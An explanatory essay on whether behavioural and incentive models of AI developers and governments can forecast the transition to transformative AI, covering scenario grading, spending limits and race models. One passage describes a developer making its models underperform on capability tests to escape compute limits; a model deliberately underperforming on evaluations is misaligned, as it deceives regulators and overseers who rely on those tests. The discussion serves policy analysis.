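# Can models of how AI developers and states behave anticipate the transition to transformative AI?

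## What these models are and what they try to predict

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The transition is the period when AI goes from assisting people to doing most economically and militarily important work. AI research gets more attention than the rest of that work because a system that can do AI research can help build its successor sooner.

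Most forecasts of the transition start from the technology, using measures such as test scores, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. Some forecasters start from the people and institutions that build, fund and regulate AI. They use behavioural models, which are explicit rules, equations, simulations or structured judgements that predict what an actor will do from its incentives or its observable conduct. Observable conduct is whatever outsiders can see an actor do or say, such as spending, hiring, releases, filings, laws and public commitments.

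The main actors are a few frontier developers and governments. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models generally trail by six to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the Chinese lag at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow the American ones so closely. The American and Chinese governments therefore matter most, though a few others, such as those of the Netherlands and Taiwan, have influence over the supply chain through their chip industries. Having few actors simplifies modelling, but one company's decision can change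 the whole field, and there are very few past decisions of that size to learn from.

AI still only assists with research at Anthropic, but its role is close to outgrowing that description. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating research inside the company and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Humans still ran the research, and Anthropic had not released the models that helped them most.

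### Five kinds of behavioural model

The simplest method is to assume that an actor will keep doing what it has been doing. Developers have multiplied the computing power ("compute") behind their models since 2020, so a forecaster can extend the curve and predict that compute will keep growing as before. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, extrapolates more carefully, from how investors make decisions. Investors could in theory pay for a jump of several orders of magnitude, but the returns are uncertain, so Epoch AI expects them to invest, deploy a product, look at the revenue and then decide again. Bigger projects take longer to go from plan to product, so if investors keep to this pattern, each round lasts longer than the one before and compute growth slows. The forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster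 assumes that the growth rate or the investment pattern will stay the same.

With enough past choices on record, a modeller can estimate a decision rule. For every week of the past few years, write down whether a developer released a model, whether a rival had released a stronger one in the previous month (R = 1 if so, 0 if not), and how many weeks had passed since the developer's own last release (W). Then fit an equation such as

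P(release this week) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bR + cW)).

The data determine a, b and c, and a large b would mean that the developer tends to respond to its rivals. OpenAI has stated an intention that resembles such a rule. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* describes a 2025 change to the company's safety framework, under which OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Estimating the rule would require a record of how OpenAI responded on many occasions when a competitor did so.

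In an incentive model, the modeller writes down what each actor stands to gain and lose and works out what it would choose, without using the history. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises one such model, of a race between two players, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute.

In simulations, people or language models play the roles of AI developers and states. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, runs tabletop exercises with participants from universities, technology companies and public policy, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. Players can make moves that nobody would have written into an equation. But a group of people plays only one game in an afternoon, and the players know it is a game. Language models could play thousands of rounds cheaply, but relying on them assumes that a language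 model told to be a cabinet minister chooses as a cabinet minister would.

Finally, forecasters can ask several informed people for probabilities and combine the answers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a plan to regulate AI developers this way. Outside assessors with employee-level access to each developer would estimate the risk that its operations will create over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company. The risk depends on what the company will do with its models as well as on the models themselves, so the assessors would also be forecasting the company's behavior.

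Real forecasts mix these methods. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that the team forecast compute early and used that forecast in the story largely unchanged. The timing forecasts came later and mostly explained the reasoning behind dates already in the draft, because moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. For government involvement, the team wrote what they thought most likely. The crucial decision in the plot is a committee vote on whether to keep racing or slow down. The team wrote an ending for each outcome, though they thought racing was more likely.

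### Three things to ask of a model

A model might try to predict when the transition will happen, what a given actor will do next, or when that actor will stop behaving as it has in the past. People often confuse these questions, but a good record on one is weak evidence that a model will answer the others well.

The AI Futures Project forecasts the dates of several milestones in the transition. The earliest is the "automated coder", which arrives when a company would choose to dismiss all its human software engineers rather than give up AI for writing software. In early 2026, the project moved its founder Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone, the date by which he gives it even odds of arriving, from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, which would fully automate AI research,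 moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's November report. The new date assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much. If developers did slow down and the milestone came in 2029, the forecast would not be wrong, but it would have been of little use to anyone who wanted to know whether they would slow down.

A forecaster can be good at predicting the next move and still miss a break. Lifland describes a version of this problem from the writing of *AI 2027*. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who picks the most likely event for each month will always leave it out, and the finished story will be too calm. Over 24 months, the chance of at least one such upheaval is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. A forecaster who says "not this month" every month will be right 97% of the time but will more likely than not miss an upheaval within two years.

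Being good at foreseeing a break also doesn't enable someone to predict when it, or anything else, will happen. Someone might correctly predict that a developer won't keep its safety promises under competition, but have no idea whether it will abandon them in March or two years later.

### How much conduct moves the date

Behavioural models would have little practical use if developers' choices could not shift the transition by more than a few days. The most direct estimates of how much those choices could shift it come from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, dated 1 December. The estimates are outputs of the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are medians of wide distributions.

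Two of them concern waiting periods, in which a developer that has finished a much more capable model may not use it to help build later models for a set number of days. Research continues meanwhile with older, weaker AI assistants. Amodei has proposed an initial legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and has committed Anthropic to try 14 days as an experiment.

The other estimate concerns pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in making a language model, in which the system learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data. Later stages train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated the effect of a delay of that length if the rest of the research continues.

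| What the developer does | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waits 60 to 90 days with every model improvement, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waits 14 days each time, throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Delays one pretraining run by 6 weeks | 2 to 3 days (for "dangerous capabilities") | no separate figure |

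"Takeoff" here means the period when AI speeds up its own improvement. Lifland calls the assumption behind the 60 to 90 day figure generous, and he thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. That last estimate is also for when dangerous capabilities arrive, a looser milestone than full automation of research, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Even so, the shorter delay has the larger effect. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks gains two or three days, while a two-week wait with every new model gains about two weeks. This is probably because the repeated wait holds back the models that speed up research, whereas researchers can use a six-week pretraining delay to improve their algorithms and then start from a stronger position. For anyone modelling how developers behave, whether a company will still follow a small rule a year later can therefore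 matter more than a newsworthy announcement.

The effects are also small compared with the uncertainty about the technology. Lifland's own median moved by about three years in one revision, and some people think it moved the wrong way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than such forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, a two-month delay matters less because there is more time anyway. The AI Futures Project discusses larger actions whose effects could rival this uncertainty, such as a full pause or a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research. Those would be sharp breaks with what developers do now, so they are the hardest to predict from past conduct.

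A simpler theory gives behavior a bigger role. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concerns the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In its model, the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. In a textbook version of the argument, A is the stock of algorithmic ideas, C is compute, and new ideas arrive at the rate dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^φ, with φ below 1. Then A can grow at a steady rate g_A only if g_A = λ·g_C / (1 − φ), where g_C is the growth rate of compute. If the horizon is proportional to C^p·A^q, its growth rate is p·g_C + q·g_A, which is a constant times g_C, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon. On this view, someone who can predict spending on compute can also predict most of the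 growth in the time horizon.

The paper's weak point, which it acknowledges, is that its set-up rules out AI improving through better software alone. According to The Indian Express, METR's investigators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. This finding does not refute the theory, because it covers only one company and the theory counts compute for experiments as well as for training. But it suggests that spending is becoming a worse guide to the date as the date gets closer.

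How developers use their compute may then be more useful to a forecaster than how much they buy. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* timing forecast, examined developers' priorities in 2025. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, it looked at whether developers were really working to speed up their own research, found a strong effort only at Anthropic, and took this as a reason to doubt a 2027 date. METR later found a marked acceleration at Anthropic. Judging the priorities correctly was evidently easier than working out what they implied for the date, because one frontier developer may be enough to bring it forward.

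### Why an actor's conduct breaks with its past

A strategic shift is a change in an actor's behaviour that one would not have expected from its past behaviour. Such a shift can happen in three ways, and the dispute over behavioural models is about one of them.

The actor may be responding to being modelled. The AI Futures Project raises a case of this in its own regulatory plan. If a government measures how capable a company's models are and sets limits on compute accordingly, the company has a reason to make its models underperform on the tests. The measure was informative while nothing hung on it, and it becomes less so once the company knows how the government uses it. (The authors expect that auditors could catch this.)

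Or the actor may learn something new. In 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after discovering how good its model Astra was at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours. In September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Outsiders without the test results could hardly have predicted either decision from OpenAI's past behavior. Neither account suggests that OpenAI was trying to be unpredictable.

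A developer's constraints may change even if its aims do not. The longer lead times that Epoch AI describes would slow it down, and a new law or a shortage of chips could do the same.

The objection from strategic adaptation holds that such models fail because actors adjust to them. Only changes in behaviour that respond to being modelled support this objection. Changes caused by new information or new constraints produce ordinary forecasting errors, which can be large, but a forecaster with better access or a better grasp of the constraints would make fewer of them. When the actor is responding to the model, improving the model may only lead the actor to respond more effectively. A rough test is whether the actor would have done the same had nobody been trying to predict it. A developer that cuts corners because a rival did would have done so anyway, and a decent model of the two developers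 could include that reaction. In practice the causes mix, and an outsider who sees only the change in behaviour will often be unable to tell them apart.

### The forecast to beat

The persistence forecast is the prediction that an actor will keep doing what it has been doing. It takes no insight or effort, so a more elaborate model is worth having only if it predicts better. One way to compare them is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and the score for a series of forecasts is the average.

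Suppose that every month for 20 months, forecasters state the probability that a developer will announce a pause in training, and the developer announces one pause in that time. The persistence forecaster says 0% every month, scores 0 in nineteen months and 1 in the month of the pause, and so averages 0.05. A forecaster who says 50% every month averages 0.25. A third forecaster uses a model that gives 60% in three of the months and 0% in the rest. If the pause comes in one of those three months, the average is (0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 20 = 0.044, slightly better than the persistence forecaster's. If the model also gave 60% in one more month without a pause, the average would be 0.062, which is worse than the persistence forecaster's.

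The persistence forecaster, which predicts that the current pattern will continue, scores well even though it misses the only event anyone cared about. The scoring has to count false alarms, because if it covered only the months in which the pattern broke, a forecaster that predicted a break every month would get the best score.

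## The case for forecasting from observed conduct

Frontier developers keep many secrets, but their largest commitments are hard to hide. Building a data centre requires planning permission, a power contract, a great many chips and usually a lender. A company can't easily back out of these arrangements once it has signed. People who forecast from observed conduct argue that a few actors with such commitments are about as predictable as strategic actors can be.

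The sums are large even for the companies involved. Epoch AI (2026) reports that AI companies' combined annual revenues reached tens of billions of dollars in 2025, and that single data centres cost comparable amounts. A company that changes its mind after committing that much still owns the data centre and probably still owes money for it.

Large organisations are also slow to change how they work. A developer plans its hiring, research and releases around the compute it expects to have. Teams defend their budgets, customers hold contracts, and managers find it easier to repeat last year's process than to invent a new one. A chief executive can overrule all this but rarely does, because it takes effort, so a developer's conduct in most months resembles its conduct the month before.

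### Why spending reveals more than statements

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for an actor that did not mean it. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that a company seriously intends to train a much larger model, and the company then announces that it will. Perhaps 95% of serious companies would make this announcement, but so would 80% of the others, because it is not a costly signal and investors like it. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's probability that the company is serious should rise only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%.

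Now suppose the company borrows $20 billion and starts building. Perhaps 60% of serious companies could raise the money, but only 3% of the others would try. The probability that the company is serious rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.03), or 95%. These percentages are made up, but the conclusion holds as long as serious companies are much more likely to do this than the others.

However, a company that abandons its training plans can still use a data centre's chips to serve customers, or rent them out, so building one costs a company that isn't serious about training less than it seems. Construction is therefore strong evidence that a company wants a lot of compute, but weaker evidence that it wants the compute for training.

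### What a spending plan rules out

Take an imaginary developer that has 200 megawatts of data centres running in January 2025. It ordered another 300 megawatts in January 2024, and its new capital spending plan adds a further 1,000. If a data centre takes two years from order to operation, the developer has at most 200 megawatts of its own during 2025, 500 during 2026 and 1,500 from January 2027. The general rule is

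capacity at date t ≤ capacity running now + capacity on order by date t − L,

where L is the lead time. So older orders set the limit for the two years after the announcement, and the new plan raises it only in 2027.

The limit on capacity also limits the size of a training run, which can't exceed the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the run's length in seconds. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, then 500 megawatts can power 250,000 chips. At 10^15 useful operations per second each, they could perform about 2 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. In 2027 the developer could do three times as much. An outsider could work this out in January 2025 without knowing anything about the chief executive's intentions.

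The developer could get around the limit by renting someone else's data centre or by putting better chips in its own. Renting is less of a problem for a forecast of the whole industry, because someone must have ordered the rented data centre. Better algorithms are a problem for forecasts of both a single developer and the industry, because they produce more capability from the same number of operations.

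More importantly, the calculation gives a maximum, which is weak evidence of how much a developer will use. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that compute grew mostly as expected in 2025, but that no leading company did a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February. This estimate is very uncertain because developers no longer say much about training compute. If it is right, the extra capacity went mainly to other uses. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run also need not change any construction contracts.

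### How well forecasters have predicted spending

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from two older forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, of how much compute transformative AI would need and when developers would have it. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. He found that both forecasts were close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But they badly underestimated algorithmic progress, assuming that efficiency would grow by 30% a year when it grew by about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would increase 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at 200%.

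The companies' willingness to spend turned out to be easier to predict than the technology, the opposite of what a sceptic of behavioural models would have expected. But this was willingness to spend across a whole industry, where one company's surprising decision can cancel out another's, so success at forecasting it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a particular company's choices.

Forecasts of revenue did worse. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, made predictions about 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was $6.4 billion. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about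 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, a reasonable persistence forecast that revenue would keep tripling would have given $19.2 billion, more than a third too low.

One of the survey's forecasting errors is evidence for persistence. The median forecaster expected the best score on Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, to reach 62%, but it reached 82%. According to Epoch AI, some forecasters had not extrapolated existing trends in test scores. Many also thought that developers would avoid reporting high scores because doing so might attract scrutiny. They would have done better to assume that scores would keep rising and developers would keep publishing them.

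The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework and stopped rating it, so the question had no answer.

### How AI 2027 did in its first year

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes many dated predictions about a fictional leading American developer, OpenBrain. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. The project's method is to write a detailed story, wait, check that events are still roughly following it, and estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

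| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading developer | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over other top American developers | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the forecast pace, though that figure depends on the averaging method. The forecasters graded 15 quantitative predictions, seven of them about compute. Across all 15, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but compute then makes up nearly half the grade. The forecasters preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Their reason was fair: they thought compute was less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Their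 choice also made their own forecast look worse.

They used the pace to revise the scenario's dates. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) during 2027. The end of 2027 is about 32 months after publication. Dividing that by the pace, 0.65, gives 49 months, which moves the end of the period to mid-2029. The same calculation moves the start to late 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved the whole period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

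*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier outside check, was more favorable. It found reality about one month behind the scenario, with essentially every prediction for August 2025 fulfilled by the end of September, though it acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify. That result is hard to reconcile with scores on SWE-bench Verified, which were still only about 81% at the end of the year.

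The error about how far ahead the leading developer is matters more for predicting conduct than the others in the table. A developer can stop for two months and stay in front if it is nine months ahead, but not if it is one month ahead. A forecaster who gets the gap wrong is therefore likely to misjudge how the leader will respond to pressure. One reader of the grading objected that "the lead" hardly means anything now, because different companies are ahead at different things. If that's right, a forecaster can't say which company to model as the leader.

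In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%. Valuations had been well behind the scenario's path in February but had roughly caught up by August. Lifland and colleagues also changed which predictions they graded. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Old predictions have to be dropped at some point, but because of this change, not all of the increase reflects faster progress. They judged the chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, to be very accurate and the chapter on mid-2026, about China's government, to be more of a miss.

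AI's contribution to the speed of AI research had lagged well behind the scenario's path, further than any other measure, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it started. In November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress there to about 1.7 times its rate without AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%.

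That figure is uncertain. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, saying that publishing it would help competitors. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam, who doubts such forecasts, uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. He and METR are therefore mostly describing different companies, and could both be right. If METR is right, a forecaster who had spent a year carefully measuring the pace of progress would still have failed to notice when it changed.

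### Few of these predictions were about decisions

The grading is a serious attempt to measure accuracy, but it hardly tests whether anyone can predict a developer's decisions. The quantitative results it discusses concern test scores, the length of tasks AI can do, compute, revenue, valuation and how much AI speeds up research, rather than decisions to withhold a model, break a promise or stop a training run. Developers' choices affect all of these measures, but slowly and in combination.

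The descriptive predictions come closer. The authors predicted that the leading developer would concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research, and that it would have a written specification of how its models should behave. They graded the second prediction as correct but easy, since it was already true when they published. A forecast that nothing would change would also have got it right.

In August 2026 the authors went further and excluded deliberate slowdowns from their forecasts. They had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for one, and some of them had assumed that there would not be one. From then on, their forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, because they thought this more informative than estimating how likely various slowdowns were. It's a sensible way to forecast a technology, but it means that the forecasts no longer test whether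 pauses can be predicted.

Lists of predictions about specific events have a more mixed record. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten predictions it had made the year before, each naming an event or a threshold and a deadline. It counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and it warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits because it grades itself. *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which depended partly on whether companies kept choosing to give good models away.

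These numbers are small and the questions weren't equally hard, but the results are consistent with trends being easier to forecast than choices.

### Leung's forecast from history

A forecaster with too few past decisions by AI developers to study can use the history of other technologies. Leung (2019) does this in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* for what she calls strategic general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy and also matter to national security. Her central claim is that the politics of such technologies follows a distinct pattern, so someone who knows it can predict what comes next for AI.

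The model has three actors: the state, firms and researchers. Each has goals, resources and constraints. Sometimes these are compatible, as when a state wants a weapon and a firm wants a customer, and sometimes they conflict, as when the firm wants to sell abroad and the state wants to keep the technology at home. The actors' relationships change over the technology's life cycle as their goals and resources change. Leung tested the model on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States and concluded that it captured much of their history.

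According to a summary, the thesis *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?* predicted that legislation would increasingly constrain AI firms, that researchers' political influence would shrink, and that the state would put more pressure on firms to serve defence and exert more control through tools such as export controls.

The last of these has held up best. The American government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, three years after Leung submitted the thesis. It had restricted exports of cryptography for decades, so the history of another technology correctly suggested what it would do. A persistence forecast based only on how governments had treated AI up to 2019 would probably have missed the chip restrictions.

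She was right about the direction of legislation, but legal constraints have come slowly. In late 2026, Mother Jones described requirements for independent audits as slowly taking shape in state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Meanwhile, outside evaluators such as METR could see only what the companies' own policies allowed.

Leung's prediction about researchers is the most interesting because it went against the recent evidence. Employees at AI firms had been protesting their employers' decisions, and some observers thought researchers were becoming more powerful, but Leung expected their influence to decline. However, concerns from OpenAI's researchers stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, and METR's researchers wrote the report that changed many forecasters' minds. Leung might reply that influence inside a company is not political influence, and that Anthropic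 still decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see. Both replies are reasonable, but they illustrate how hard it is to show that the prediction is wrong.

The summary gives no date or probability for any of these predictions, so they are hard to score against a persistence forecast and of limited use to someone who needs to know what a government will do next year. The three cases are all American, which makes them a weaker guide to how the Chinese state will treat its own developers. But the model does give a reason to expect certain changes before they show up in the recent record, which extrapolation can't do.

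### Where persistence stops working

Those who forecast from observed conduct have to make one main concession, which is that past patterns predict well only between turning points, the dates when a trend or a pattern of conduct breaks. The AI Futures Project's grading method reflects this. Before estimating a pace, the project checks whether events are still roughly on the scenario's path or "veering off in a different direction entirely", in which case there is no useful pace to estimate. The concession weakens the case only a little, because most months contain no turning point and forecasters can still use the limits that construction sets.

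Spending is predictable because it is expensive to reverse, but the same reasoning suggests that past conduct will be a less reliable guide to decisions that are easier to change. A developer can postpone a release, stop a training run or drop a safety commitment, sometimes within a day and without cancelling any of its data centres. A forecaster can therefore know how much compute a company will have in two years and still not know whether it will be using that compute to train its next model. The dispute is about whether the forecaster could have known that in advance.

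## The case for modelling incentives

People who model incentives judge whether a developer will keep a safety promise by asking what the company gives up by keeping it and what it gets in return.

Suppose a company has always released its models within a month of finishing them, because the first to release wins the customers. Then a new law makes developers pay for any harm their models do. A decision rule fitted to the old releases will keep predicting quick ones until the data include enough slow ones to change it. Economists call this weakness the Lucas critique. A forecaster who had modelled the company's gain from being first could subtract the expected damages on the day the law passed and see whether a quick release would still be profitable.

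The modeller writes down every actor's gains and losses, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. The calculation can still be right if actors break from their past habits, but not if the gains and losses are wrong.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and some maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

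A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 but not much if they range from 0 to 10.

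What the teams choose depends on what they know. Take first the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams have settled on the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a sliver, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to its own risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/µ = 1/n, so

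s = µ / (e·n),

or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners and the strong ones have less need to. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e (again up to 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Were it any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 2:

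| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer and more teams make it more dangerous, as one would expect. The surprise is that knowledge raises the danger. A team that has no idea where it stands gets little from a small cut in safety, because the cut will probably make no difference to who wins. Two teams that know they are nearly level also know that a small cut could decide the race. (Ignorance is always safest in this model, but when enmity and µ are both low, full information can be safer than private information.)

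The key variable for forecasters is the leading developer's lead. In 2025 it was much smaller than *AI 2027* had predicted. In this model a smaller lead is worse for safety, though nobody knows how many months of lead correspond to one unit of Δ.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that teams work faster when they take fewer safety precautions. The second is that each team chooses its safety level only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

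### How near the prize is

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how developers' conduct changes with how far they are from supremacy in some area of AI. A developer that follows safety procedures needs W rounds to reach supremacy, and one that skips them is s times as fast. Each round brings a small benefit b, and reaching supremacy first brings a large prize B. Skipping the procedures saves money, but a developer that always skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains.

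Each developer's strategy is always safe, always unsafe, or conditional. A conditional developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. In the simulated population of 100, developers tend to imitate whoever is doing better and occasionally try a strategy at random, so nobody has to calculate a best reply.

If the ordinary benefits are b = 4 a round and the prize is B = 10,000, then in a race of 100 rounds the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the ordinary benefits, and unsafe developers take over unless the risk of a setback is very high. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 a round, and the safe and conditional developers do best.

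One can work out the thresholds for the short race by considering only the prize. Two safe developers split it. Two unsafe developers also split it, s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off safe when s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But they may not choose safety even then. Suppose a developer's rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize if the rival is safe and nothing otherwise, an average of one quarter. Before accounting for s and p, an unsafe developer gets the whole prize if the rival is safe and half otherwise, an average of three quarters. Safety therefore does better only when 3s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

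If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between these values, everyone would be better off if all developers took precautions, but the population drifts towards skipping them.

The cause is a single large prize for whoever finishes first. If that assumption holds, a developer's careful record from when the prize looked distant is poor evidence of what it will do when the prize looks close, even if its leaders and their values haven't changed. The belief that the prize is close may matter as much as whether it is. In a companion paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues warn that advertising human-level AI as imminent could itself speed up the race and reduce precautions.

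Seven years later, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired up 338 online participants, each playing a company. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played unsafe throughout had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

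By the 2019 formula, conduct should change at around 78%, though the payoffs in the experiment were slightly different. But the 60% and 90% groups played unsafe about equally often. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

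Fernández Domingos and Han found this in exploratory analyses after their planned hypotheses had failed, and their participants were people playing online for small sums, not frontier developers. Still, the result counts against forecasting from payoffs alone. A large change in the payoffs hardly changed what people did, while a simple rule based on the rival's last move, which a forecaster could estimate from past conduct, had some predictive power. The modellers can reply that their theory includes copying a rival as a strategy, but they would then have to use the theory to predict how much copying to expect, as well as to explain it afterwards.

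### From prisoner's dilemma to trust dilemma

The usual argument that states will race is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this argument in *Against racing to AGI* in order to argue against it. In their version, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and one that holds back alone gets 0. They trace this ranking to four beliefs: that AI as capable as people in every field is feasible soon, that it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that others are racing or soon will be.

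Sometimes a model's conclusion follows directly from the payoffs it assumes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each competing economy a utility equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. An economy that pauses for safety while its rival continues is worse off by that measure, so both race with as little safety as possible. Because the formula has no term for catastrophe, a modeller who uses it couldn't predict a pause, however frightened the governments became.

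Changing one ranking, so that each state prefers a mutual pause to racing alone, produces a different game. A state no longer gains by racing while the other pauses, but it still doesn't want to be the only one that pauses. This game is called a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, and it has two equilibria, one in which both states race and one in which both pause.

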